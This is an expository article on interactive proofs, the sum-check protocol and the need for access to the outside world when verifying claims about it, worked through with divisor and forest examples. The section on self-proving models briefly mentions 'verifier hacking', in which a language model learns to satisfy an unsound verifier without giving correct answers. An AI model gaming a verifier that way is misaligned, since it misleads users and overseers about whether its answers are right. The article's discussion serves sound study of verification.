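# The shared input in interactive proofs, and what happens when the claim is about the outside world

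## What an interactive proof is and what both parties are given

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover, who is untrusted and may have any amount of computing power, claims that something is true. The verifier, who can do only modest computations, asks questions, tosses coins, and finally accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently developed a closely related idea, which he called Arthur-Merlin games. Complexity theorists later showed that a verifier can check far more through interaction than from a written proof, and cryptographers used the theory to build protocols that let a small computer check the work of a large one.

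The theory of interactive proofs starts from an object that both parties already have, such as a number, a graph, a formula or a table of data. Most texts call it the common input, though the computer scientist Paul Beame writes "shared input" in his lecture notes. But many claims that people want checked are about things nobody can hand over, such as a forest in which some number of trees are said to be sick. Whether the guarantee still holds in those cases, and what it takes to keep it, depends on the role the shared input plays in the proof.

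### The definition

Let L be a set of strings, namely the ones for which some claim is true. L might be the set of all triples (a, b, g) in which g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. What the prover asserts always has the form "x is in L", for one particular string x. In the definition that Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, work from, the prover and the verifier V both hold x and exchange messages over a number of rounds. V's messages may also depend on random bits that V draws. V then decides, and two conditions have to hold:

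- *Completeness*: for every x in L there is a prover P such that Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every x not in L, and for every prover P\*, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P\*] ≤ δ.

The probabilities are over V's random bits, and δ is the soundness error. (Some textbooks relax the first condition, requiring only that V accept the honest prover with high probability.) The soundness error is easy to reduce by repeating the protocol. If δ is 1/2 and V runs the protocol twenty times with fresh random bits, accepting only if every run accepts, the error is at most 2^-20, less than one in a million.

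Soundness must hold against any cheating prover P\*, even one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of V's program. P\* lacks only advance knowledge of V's coin tosses. The condition bounds only the chance that V accepts x when x is not in L. Completeness and soundness both open with "for every x", and the definition does not cover where x came from or whether it describes anything. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, states the usual convention explicitly: both parties have direct access to the common input, and reading any one bit of it takes one step.

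An ordinary written proof is an interactive proof with one message and no coin tosses. Suppose the claim is that a network of 1,000 people contains five who all know each other. The prover names the five, and the verifier checks that all ten pairs know each other. The opposite claim, that no such five exist, has no comparably obvious short written proof, but interaction and coin tosses help. Goldreich describes a simple interactive proof for it that uses the sum-check protocol, a method for verifying a huge sum without adding it up. The general theorem, from around 1990, is that every claim a computer can decide with polynomial memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier.

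### Arguments and delegation

Some protocols stop a cheating prover only if the prover's abilities are limited. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the word *argument* for any protocol in which the verifier's faith in the claim must ultimately rest on an assumption. In their own earlier protocol, for example, a prover with a very fast method of factoring integers could have "proved" a falsehood, and nobody has shown that no such method exists. They also allowed other kinds of assumptions, including physical ones and the assumption that two provers cannot communicate while the protocol runs. The term is now used more narrowly, for a system that meets the soundness condition against provers who run in polynomial time but may fail against stronger ones.

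That is often good enough because, as Brassard and Crépeau pointed out, a cheater has to break the assumption during the conversation, so a method that takes months on a supercomputer would not help her. But the dependence on an unproved assumption looks hard to remove, since Goldreich shows that exhibiting an argument that is not also a proof would settle a major open question about the limits of efficient computation.

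The main practical use of both kinds is delegating computation. A client with a weak machine sends a job to a strong server and wants to check the result faster than by redoing the job. The original definition is of little help here because it lets the honest prover use far more computing power than any real server has. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore asked for *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in close to linear time. The verifier could in principle do such a job alone, so she gains only speed, but the gain can be large. In the network of 1,000 people, a brute-force search for five mutual acquaintances goes through about eight trillion groups, while the verifier makes only ten look-ups.

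More general computations can be described as a circuit with n input bits, S gates, and a longest chain of D gates, each of which needs the output of the one before. If the wiring is regular enough, the verifier's running time in the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum grows roughly as n + D, times factors logarithmic in S, while the prover's grows as a polynomial in S. The verifier can therefore check a wide, shallow computation quickly even if it has very many gates. The n term remains because she must read the input, which she can do only because she has it.

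### A small proof, worked through

Take the claim that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. The prover sends two integers, 7 and −3, as evidence that

21 = 7·462 − 3·1071.

The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1071 = 21·51 and 462 = 21·22. She then checks the equation by computing 7·462 − 3·1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. All three checks pass, so she accepts.

These checks prove that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both also divides 7·462 − 3·1071, which is 21.

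A prover who lies fails at least one of the checks. If he claims 7, which divides both numbers, he needs integers a and b such that 462a + 1071b = 7. None exist, because every such combination is a multiple of 21. If he claims 42, he can correctly write 42 = 14·462 − 6·1071, but 42 does not divide 1071. The verifier uses no randomness, and the soundness error is zero.

The prover finds the 7 and the −3 with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. The divisions here are 1071 = 2·462 + 147, 462 = 3·147 + 21, and 147 = 7·21. Working backwards, 21 = 462 − 3·147 = 462 − 3·(1071 − 2·462), which simplifies to the equation above. The verifier saves no work on numbers this small, since Euclid's algorithm takes only three divisions. The algorithm usually needs more steps for longer numbers, while the verifier's list of operations stays the same.

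Each of the three checks uses 1071 or 462 or both. If the verifier has 1072 instead of 1071, the same proof fails, because 21 does not divide 1072 and 7·462 − 3·1072 is 18, not 21. The coefficients 7 and −3 are evidence only when the verifier uses them with the numbers she holds.

### Models trained to prove their answers

This divisor proof is also the test case in a line of machine learning research. A user who knows that a language model gets 90% of algebra questions right does not know whether to believe its answer to her question. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier, an ordinary program that a human has written and analysed.

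Let F be the function that gives the right answer to each question, and let μ be the distribution from which questions come. The verifier V receives the question x and the proposed answer y. V must be sound in the strict sense: for every x, every wrong y and every prover, it accepts with probability at most s. The model P produces an answer y to x and then responds to V's queries. Amit and colleagues define the model's *verifiability* as

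Pr[V accepts (x, y) after questioning P], with x drawn from μ and y from P's output on x,

and P is β-*self-proving* if this probability is at least β. The two halves of the guarantee are of different strengths, on purpose. Soundness covers every question. Completeness shrinks to an average over μ, because no training method can promise a model that never fails. It follows that a β-self-proving model is right with probability at least β − s, since a wrong answer gets past V with probability at most s.

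The researchers trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of integers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 unseen pairs, asking for the greatest common divisor and the two coefficients. They tried several kinds of training. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own attempts, and the training algorithm updates it only on those the verifier accepts. A model that never produces a valid proof would never be updated, so they applied this method to a model already trained with transcript learning. In *annotated* transcript learning, the training examples also show the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm.

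| Training | Correct answer | Answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

An accepted proof guarantees that the answer is correct, since the soundness error is zero here. A rejection is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The model trained with plain transcript learning failed to prove about 40% of its answers, but only 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so roughly 97 in 100 of the rejected answers were right. With annotations, rejections were rarer, and about a third of the rejected answers were wrong. The annotated runs took about 75 minutes each, while the verifier-feedback run took over a month on the same machine. The annotated models also proved answers for pairs on which Euclid's algorithm needs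 more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in November 2024 and which is now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of their verifier feedback. The paper's guarantee did not carry over to this later work, whose verifiers "have rarely been provably sound", as coauthor Orr Paradise remarks in *Self-Proving Models*, a 2026 lecture at MIT. A model can learn to satisfy an unsound verifier without giving correct answers, and Paradise's list of work in progress includes "verifier hacking" as the pessimistic outcome when soundness holds only on average. The list also includes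 training one model to prove its answers to many verifiers, since so far each task needs its own model.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) take up the idea in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, proposing "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns a machine-checkable proof with its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes self-proving models, which face their verifier each time somebody uses them, from most work on provers and verifiers in machine learning, which uses the verifier for training. Chen and colleagues identify the most important limit for claims about the world: self-proving models deal with computations that already have interactive proofs, and the classical proofs exist for computations specified in full mathematical detail, for instance as a program for an idealised computer.

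### From numbers to trees

Suppose the two numbers are counts. A nursery reports delivering 1071 oak seedlings and 462 pines, and a forester wants to plant them in rows of equal length, one species to a row, with none left over. The longest possible row is the greatest common divisor, 21 seedlings. A self-proving model gives this answer with its two coefficients, and the forester's verifier accepts. But the nursery miscounted, and there are actually 1070 oaks, so the greatest common divisor is 2.

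The proof correctly established that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and it would have been just as valid if the crates had been empty. The forester needed somebody to count the seedlings, so a better model or a smaller soundness error would not have helped her.

Suppose a forest has 2^20 (1,048,576) trees, numbered so that twenty bits identify any tree. A string w records the state of the forest with one bit per tree, 1 if the tree is infected and 0 if it is healthy. A prover who claims to have examined every tree announces that k of them are infected.

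If both parties hold w, the claim is very easy to check. The verifier adds up about a million bits, which takes a computer a moment, and does not need the prover. The forest case is hard because nobody has given the verifier w. To learn even one of its entries, somebody has to walk to a tree and look at its bark and leaves.

Once both parties have the string w, it serves three purposes. First, it fixes the meaning of the claim. "k trees are infected" becomes "the entries of w add up to k", so nobody can later dispute how much rot counts as an infection or on which day the survey took place. Second, it supplies the values for the verifier's checks, just as 1071 and 462 supplied the numbers to divide and multiply. Third, it determines when the soundness bound δ applies, which is when the entries of w do not add up to k, whatever the condition of the trees.

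Having the prover supply the string doesn't fix the problem, because the string may not match the forest. If she wants the forest to look healthy, she can send 1,048,576 zeros and claim that k is 0. The verifier adds them up, gets 0 and correctly accepts the claim about the string, even though half the trees may be dying.

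## Where the verifier uses the input in the sum-check protocol

In the divisor proof, the verifier needed 1071 or 462 for every check. In the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, she needs the input only at the end. She questions the prover for many rounds without looking at the input, then computes a single number from it. A 2020 post by ZKProof, a group that works on standards for cryptographic proofs, calls sum-check the only "hammer" that a designer of efficient interactive proofs needs. Many other protocols build on sum-check, so a verifier who doesn't have the input faces the same problem in all of them.

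### Extending a table to a finite field

The protocol does its arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and −1 is the same number as 100. Because 101 is prime, division by anything except zero also works. As in school algebra, two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so two different straight lines cross at most once.

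Take a forest of four trees, with two bits a and b to identify each tree and a 1 for each infected one:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three trees are infected. To get the low-degree extension of this table, multiply each entry by an expression that equals 1 at its own tree and 0 at the other three, and add up the results:

X(a,b) = 1·(1−a)(1−b) + 0·(1−a)b + 1·a(1−b) + 1·ab = 1 − b + ab.

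When a and b are bits, X(a,b) is the entry in the table. No other polynomial of degree at most one in each variable has this property, so the table determines X. X is also defined for other pairs of field elements, such as X(5,7) = 1 − 7 + 35 = 29.

The extension is useful because it magnifies small differences. Suppose a second table is the same except that tree (1,1) is healthy. The two tables differ in one place out of four, but their extensions differ by ab, which is zero only if a or b is zero, so they agree at only 201 of the 10,201 points. Comparing the extensions at a random point therefore reveals the difference about 98% of the time.

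### The protocol on four trees

The prover claims that the four entries add up to 3. He first sends a polynomial in a alone, which should be X(a,0) + X(a,1). Since X(a,0) = 1 and X(a,1) = a, an honest prover sends 1 + a. The verifier sets a to 0 and then to 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.

That shows only that the message is consistent with the claim. To test the message itself, she picks a random number from the field, say 5, and sends it to the prover. His polynomial equals 6 at 5, so he is now committed to the claim that X(5,0) + X(5,1) = 6, a sum of two terms instead of the original four. To support this claim, he sends the polynomial X(5,b) = 1 + 4b. She again substitutes 0 and 1, gets 1 and 5, and confirms that they add up to 6.

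The verifier then picks a second random number, say 7. The prover's latest polynomial equals 29 there, so the only remaining claim is that X(5,7) = 29. She computes X(5,7) from the table, gets 29 and accepts. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the general protocol as converting a claim about a sum of 2^N values into a claim about one value at a random point.

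Suppose the prover wants the verifier to believe that only one tree is infected. He cannot send 1 + a, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so he sends a instead. After she replies with 5, he needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so he sends 2 + b.

| Step | Honest prover, total 3 | Cheating prover, total 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 1 + a | a |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
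| Its value at 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second message | 1 + 4b | 2 + b |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Its value at 7 | 29 | 9 |
| X(5,7), from the table | 29 | 29 |

The cheat passes every check on his messages, and the verifier catches him only because 9 is not 29. He would have passed that check too if her second random number had been 34, since 2 + b and 1 + 4b both equal 36 modulo 101 when b = 34. In general, a cheat has to send a wrong polynomial in some round and hope that it agrees with the right one at the verifier's random number. *Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015) gives the soundness error for v variables, with degree at most d in each, as at most v·d divided by the size of the field, which is 2/101 here.

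The verifier must also check that each message is a polynomial of low enough degree, which in this example means a straight line. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) points out that the soundness proof depends on this check. Without it, a cheating prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals −1 at 0 and agrees with 1 + a at the other hundred points. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, as the false claim requires. Unless the verifier's random number is 0, the prover can then send honest messages and pass every remaining check, including the last.

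A verifier who does not have the four entries can carry out every step in the table except the last. If she asks the prover for X(5,7), he says 9, and she accepts. The prover can do this for any total, not only 1, because he can always find straight lines that pass the running checks. Without the last check, the soundness error therefore rises from 2/101 to 1. Textbook descriptions avoid the problem by giving the verifier an oracle that returns the polynomial's value at any point she names. Thaler notes that this assumption fails in applications, where the polynomial depends on the input data and somebody has to compute the value from them.

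### From four trees to a million

A forest of 2^20 trees needs twenty bits to label each tree, so its extension has twenty variables and the protocol takes twenty rounds. The prime has to be larger than the number of trees, since totals of 104 and 3 are equal modulo 101. A convenient choice is 2^61 − 1, which Cormode, Thaler and Yi used in the experiments for *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011). The soundness error is then at most 20 divided by 2^61 − 1, which is less than one in 10^17. The prover sends one straight line per round, for a total of forty numbers.

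The last check does not shrink in the same way. The value of the extension at a random point is a weighted sum of the table's entries, and the weights depend only on the point. For the four trees and the point (5,7), the weights are 24, −28, −30 and 35, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). Adding the weights of the infected trees gives 24 − 30 + 35 = 29. With a million trees there are a million weights, each a product of twenty factors, and none of them is zero unless one of the random numbers happens to be 0 or 1. If the condition of any one tree changes, the value changes, so a verifier who is missing even one entry cannot do the check.

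If the verifier has the whole table, the protocol saves her no work on a plain count, because adding up the entries is easier than computing the weighted sum. It helps when the sum is far longer than the input. Lund and his colleagues used it to count the ways of making a logical formula true. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 possible settings, too many for any computer to try. But the verifier can turn the formula into a polynomial, writing xy for "x and y" and 1 − x for "not x", and evaluate it at random numbers. The last check takes about as long as reading the formula, which is the shared input here and is short. Nobody has a short formula for which trees in a forest are infected, so the input there is the full table.

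### A circuit ends in the same check

Most computations that people delegate are more complicated than one sum. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum handles them by running sum-check once for each layer of a circuit.

Suppose that trees (0,0) and (0,1) stand side by side, as do (1,0) and (1,1), and the question is in how many of these pairs both trees are infected. A small circuit can compute this. One layer multiplies the two entries of each pair, which gives 1·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1, and the next layer adds the products and outputs 1. The extension of the two products is P(a) = a. A slightly simplified run of the protocol goes as follows:

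1. The prover claims that P(0) + P(1) = 1 and sends P(a) = a. The verifier checks that 0 + 1 = 1 and picks the random number 4. The claim is now that P(4) = 4.
2. P(4) is a weighted sum of the two products, with weights −3 and 4. Written with the entries of the input, it is the sum of (7c − 3)·X(c,0)·X(c,1) over c = 0 and c = 1. The prover sends this expression as a polynomial in c, which is 7c² − 3c. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 0 and 4, add up to 4, and picks the random number 5. The polynomial's value there is 160, or 59 modulo 101.
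3. The prover states that X(5,0) = 1 and X(5,1) = 5. She checks that (35 − 3)·1·5 is also 160.
4. To reduce these two claims to one, he sends X(5,b) = 1 + 4b. She checks that it gives 1 and 5 at the right places, picks 7, and is left with the claim that X(5,7) = 29.

The question was about pairs of trees, but the exchange has reached the same number as the count of single trees. The verifier never computed the products herself. A larger circuit has more layers, but each phase still reduces a claim about one point in a layer's extension to a claim about one point in the extension of the layer below. A false claim about the output leads, except with small probability, to a false claim about the next layer, and so on down to the input.

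The verifier also needs to know how the gates connect, but she can work that out from a short description of the circuit without seeing any data. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of their 2008 conference paper, call evaluating the input's extension the verifier's "heaviest" computation. This evaluation does not depend on the circuit. Their main theorem shows that if an oracle supplies this value, her running time depends only on the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size, and no longer grows in proportion to the length of the input.

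Earlier proof systems with similar techniques assumed that the prover was already bound to a long string encoding the whole computation. Goldwasser and colleagues could not assume this for a single prover answering over a network, so their protocol makes the prover justify claims about each layer with claims about the next. This works only because the chain ends at a layer whose values the verifier already has.

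### A verifier who sees the data once

The verifier does not always have to store the data. In the protocols of *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011), she only needs to extract the value of the extension at one random point from the data. That value is a weighted sum, so she can compute it incrementally as the entries arrive, in any order.

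With the four trees, she secretly picks 5 and 7 before the first entry arrives. Her running value starts at 0. Tree (0,0) is infected, so she adds its weight and has 24. Tree (0,1) is healthy and adds nothing. Trees (1,0) and (1,1) are both infected, and their weights bring the value to −6 and then to 29. She can now forget the four entries and keep only 5, 7 and 29. *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) calls such a value a fingerprint and uses it to let a verifier with little memory check any entry of a long string. For the full forest, she keeps twenty random numbers and one fingerprint, which take about 170 bytes, while the table takes 131,072 bytes.

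This does help with counting, because she can choose the question after the data have gone. After storing her 21 numbers, she might ask how many trees between numbers 300,000 and 400,000 are infected. Without a prover, she would need memory proportional to the size of the table to answer an unforeseen question exactly. Cormode and colleagues showed that with a prover, her memory and the length of the conversation grow only with the logarithm of the table's size. She runs sum-check on the product of two extensions, one for the trees and one for a table that has a 1 for every tree in the range. She already has the fingerprint for the trees, and she can quickly compute the value of the range's extension at her random point.

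The verifier must keep her random numbers secret until she uses them. A cheating prover who claimed a total of 1 and knew in advance that she would use 7 after 5 could send 16 + 74b as his second message. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as required, and its value at 7 is 29, so he would pass the last check. The verifier reveals her numbers one by one during the conversation, so most protocols of this kind allow only one question for each set of secret numbers, as Thaler explains. A verifier who expects to ask ten questions can prepare ten fingerprints as the data go past.

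Cormode, Thaler and Yi had in mind a data owner who uploads records to a cloud service and later queries them. The owner and the service both see the same stream. If the service later loses or changes a record, the fingerprint exposes it. But if a record was already wrong when the owner uploaded it, the fingerprint is that of the wrong table, and the checks will still pass. A forester who wanted a fingerprint of the forest itself would need far less memory than if she stored every result, but she would still have to visit all 1,048,576 trees and enter each result in her calculator.

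### When the prover commits to a table

If the verifier never sees the data, the prover can still fix them in advance by writing them in a table and sending a commitment, a short message that binds him to the table. One way to do this is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left, which he sends. To open one entry out of 2^20 later, he reveals it with twenty other codes, and the verifier checks that together they hash to the code he sent.

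In sum-check, the verifier needs the value of the extension at a random point, and a polynomial commitment lets the prover open that value. *ZKPROV* (2025), a scheme for proving where a language model's data came from, uses a polynomial commitment that has the same small size for any polynomial. The prover must commit before the verifier chooses her random numbers. In the last check, she compares his final claim with the value he opens and verifies a proof that this value fits the commitment.

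Such a protocol is an argument in the sense of the previous section, because a prover who could break the cryptography could open the commitment to any value he chose. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian, in which the prover hashes a long proof to a short string. Many systems now in use follow the same pattern. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) describes SNARKs, which are short non-interactive proofs, as a commitment to some data followed by a proof that the data are valid. He argues that the fastest SNARKs rely on sum-check for that validity proof.

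The commitment stops the cheat who sent a and 2 + b. No table of zeros and ones has an extension with the value 9 at (5,7), because no selection of the weights 24, −28, −30 and 35 adds up to 9 modulo 101. But he can cheat more easily by committing to a table in which only tree (1,1) is infected, whose extension is ab, and then following the protocol honestly. His messages are a and 5b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 and 5 respectively. He opens the commitment at (5,7) to 35, which matches 5b at b = 7. The verifier accepts a total of 1, although three trees are infected.

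Soundness now concerns the committed table, and the claim about that table is true, as it was for the string of zeros in the previous section. A further run of sum-check could prove that every committed entry is a 0 or a 1, which would also be true. The commitment only keeps the prover from changing the table later. This is one reason designers may require more than a commitment. *ZKPROV*, for example, also requires a signature on the data.

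The verifier lacks only one number, the value at (5,7). If it is 29, the committed table is wrong, and if it is 35, the table is very probably right. She can't measure this value directly because no tree stands at (5,7). She can walk to tree (1,0) and examine its bark, but the value at (5,7) is a weighted sum of the conditions of all four trees. To get it, she would need either the whole table or an oracle that can answer at such points. Chen and colleagues study the oracle case.

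If she drew her random numbers only from 0 and 1, the last check would always fall on a real tree, but she would lose the magnification that the extension provides. Suppose the prover commits to a table of the whole forest with one false entry and then follows the protocol honestly. The verifier visits the tree that her twenty random bits pick out and compares it with the committed entry. She catches him only if it is the tree he lied about, which has a chance of one in 1,048,576.

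## Why a claim about an unseen world cannot be proved without access to it

If a verifier can check only one tree in the forest, no protocol is better at catching a single false entry than checking a tree at random, and a verifier who checks no trees has no protection. The proof is short and works for any claim about the world.

### Two forests and one conversation

Suppose every tree in one forest is healthy, and half the trees in another are infected. The prover claims that no tree is infected. The verifier cannot visit either forest, but she has some protocol by which an honest prover in the healthy forest convinces her with probability 2/3.

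Now suppose the verifier talks to a prover in the infected forest. He ignores the trees around him and sends each message the honest prover would have sent from the healthy forest. Her decision depends only on her coin tosses and the messages she receives, and both have the same probabilities as before, so she also accepts the false claim with probability 2/3. In any protocol, her soundness error is at least as large as her probability of accepting the true claim.

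Extra rounds don't help, because the cheat answers each new question as the honest prover would. A faster computer doesn't help either, because nothing in the conversation depends on which forest it is about. Cryptography stops provers who would need an infeasible computation to cheat, but this cheat does the same computation as the honest prover, using a list of zeros instead of a survey. A signature from somebody who had examined the trees would help, but it relies on that person's access to the forest.

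An honest prover may need to collect data during the conversation, and a cheating prover can make that data up. One of the proofs in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses such a cheating prover. Whenever the honest prover would collect a sample, the cheating prover generates one from the distribution that would make his claim true.

The argument needs a second forest that the verifier can't rule out. She can accept without access to the forest that the number of infected trees is between 0 and 1,048,576, because that is true of every forest.

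### What q looks can achieve

Suppose the verifier may visit q trees, choosing each one based on everything she has heard and seen so far. Each visit shows her the tree's true condition. The claim is again that no tree is infected. In the forest where the claim is false, a fraction δ of the trees, chosen at random, is infected, and the prover again behaves as the honest prover would in the healthy forest.

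Compare the two conversations when all the coin tosses are the same. In the healthy forest she visits some q trees and finds nothing. In the infected forest everything goes identically until she reaches an infected tree. Each of the q trees on her route is infected with probability δ, so the chance that at least one of them is infected is at most qδ. Hence

Pr[V accepts in the infected forest] ≥ Pr[V accepts in the healthy forest] − qδ.

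If she is to accept the truth with probability at least 2/3 and the falsehood with probability at most 1/3, then qδ must be at least 1/3, which means

q ≥ 1/(3δ).

The cheat's probability of success in the infected forest is an average over all the places where the infection might be. If q is too small, the cheat must succeed more than a third of the time in at least one of these forests. This breaks soundness, which has to hold in every forest.

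Even with a prover's help, the verifier must visit at least 349,526 of 2^20 trees to catch a single infected one. Without the prover, she would have to visit two thirds of the forest, or 699,051 trees. If 2% of the trees are infected, which is about 21,000, she needs at least 17 visits with the prover's help. If she instead visits 55 random trees on her own, she misses the infection with probability 0.98^55, just under 1/3, so even an ideal protocol could spare her only 38 of those visits.

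The verifier can check the opposite claim, that at least one tree is infected, by examining one tree that the prover names, but examining one tree cannot establish that all the others are healthy.

Complexity theorists have known about this obstacle since the 1980s. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 for which some claims of the "no exceptions" kind have no interactive proof. An oracle here is a source that answers questions about single places and reveals nothing else. They conjectured that some such claims have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues refuted the conjecture with the sum-check protocol. Their proof does not *relativize*, meaning it fails when the claim depends on an arbitrary oracle, because the last check is at a random point where such an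 oracle has no answer.

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser extended the 1986 result to many provers in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, using a claim of the same form as "every tree is healthy". Their counting argument applies to the forest as follows. If the verifier visits at most 400 trees per conversation, there is a tree she visits in at most 400 of every 1,048,576 runs. Infecting that tree makes the claim false but changes almost none of her decisions, however many provers she questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a similar impossibility in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) for protocols that need to be sound only against provers with limited computing power.

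One proposal aims to reduce the number of samples the verifier needs by changing the prover's incentives. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) study buyers who want to check a dataset before paying for it. They consider it unrealistic to expect each buyer to already hold a large sample of the data. Using several provers with the same data would not remove the need for samples, at least when the claim is that a distribution is uniform, because they could answer as if the claim were true as easily as one prover could. As a direction for future work, they suggest that the verifier hold samples in only some rounds and hide which rounds those are. A prover who gains when the verifier accepts and loses when the verifier rejects would then do best to answer as if the verifier always had samples. This would lower the average number of samples, though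 not to zero, and would deter only provers who care about the payoff.

### Giving up exactness or assuming structure

The number of looks needed depends on δ, the share of places where the true and false worlds differ. A protocol that uses few looks must ensure that δ is not tiny.

The usual solution is to prove a weaker claim. *Sample-Based Proofs of Proximity*, by Goldberg and Rothblum, defines a proof of proximity as one in which the verifier must accept every input that has the property, but need only reject inputs that are ε-far from having it. An input is ε-far if at least a fraction ε of its entries would have to change for it to have the property. With ε at 2%, a forest with 20,000 infected trees may pass as healthy. That may be good enough for a timber buyer, but an official who has to certify that a quarantined pest is absent needs a stronger claim.

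She can keep the exact claim if she knows something about the world's structure. If this disease, when present, always infected at least 21,000 trees, checking 55 random trees would be a fair test of whether it was present. The low-degree extension provides mathematical structure. It magnifies small differences, so if an oracle could return the extension's value at a random point, δ would be close to 1 and one query could be enough. Chen and colleagues have protocols for oracles with this structure, and others for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

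### Kinds of access

The bound of 1/(3δ) assumes the verifier can go to any tree. Often she can't, and what she can check with the prover's help then depends on what she can ask for.

| Access | What the verifier chooses | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen queries | A tree, say number 300,000 | Its condition |
| Random samples | Nothing | The number and condition of a random tree |
| Conditional samples | A set of trees, say the north slope | The number and condition of a random tree in that set |
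| Sampler with a chosen seed | A string of bits, the seed | The record that the sampler produces from it |

Goldberg and Rothblum study random samples because many observers cannot choose their data. A website has data only on the people who happen to use it, and a weather forecaster may depend on sensors in random locations. Suppose the forest consists of two plots planted in the same pattern, and the prover claims that every tree is in the same condition as its twin in the other plot. A verifier who can choose which trees to inspect visits a few random pairs of twins. If she gets only random trees, her sample will seldom include both twins of a pair, and without a prover the number of samples she needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of trees.

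Goldberg and Rothblum show that a single exchange with a prover removes this dependence on the size of the forest. For example, the verifier can pick a random tree, tell the prover its position within its plot but not which of the two plots it is in, and ask for its condition. If the trees at that position in both plots are alike, he knows the answer, but if they differ, he can only guess. When 2% of the pairs differ, each sample exposes him with probability 1%, so about 110 samples reduce his chance of going undetected to one in three.

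Conditional samples come from *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012). The tester names a subset of the possible outcomes, and the oracle returns a random draw from the unknown distribution restricted to that subset. In the forest, this covers both weaker kinds of access, since a set containing one tree gives a chosen query and the set of all trees gives a random sample. It can also be far stronger. If an outcome includes the tree's condition, the verifier can ask for a random infected tree, and one request settles whether there are any. But to fill that request, someone else must already have found the infected trees.

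A sampler is a program that turns a string of random bits, called a seed, into a record, such as an invented patient or an exam question. Couteau and colleagues call the ability to run the sampler on a chosen seed gray-box access. The same seed always gives the same record, so the prover and the verifier can examine the same cases without sending them to each other. The outputs for all possible seeds form one long string, and each seed marks a place in it. The verifier can therefore check a claim about the sampler's output by choosing which places to query.

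*White-box* access goes further and gives the verifier the sampler's own circuit. As *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) points out, she could then learn the whole distribution exactly by trying every seed, if she had enough time. With this access, the two parties again have a shared input, the circuit.

### What the verifier has to trust

All these forms of access rest on the assumption that the answers are true. Couteau and colleagues call even a human judgment or a physical measurement a "query", but acknowledge that the real process may be very different from what the word suggests. If a forester mistakes frost damage for infection, her proof is sound for the forest as she would diagnose it, but may be wrong about which trees are infected.

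The answers also have to come from the object the claim is about. Suppose the verifier audits a computer model of the forest because calling a sampler takes less effort than walking. The certificate then covers the simulated trees. If the total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution is at most τ, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than τ, the real infection rate is within τ of the simulated one. But the protocol does not establish τ, and establishing it may take many real samples. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a species makes up a share β of the simulated trees, the bound on the error of its infection rate is 2τ/(β − τ). With τ at 1% and β at 5%, that is 50 percentage points, which makes the certificate almost worthless for that species. A certificate for one version of a machine learning model also does not cover the next version,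 just as a survey in June does not cover August.

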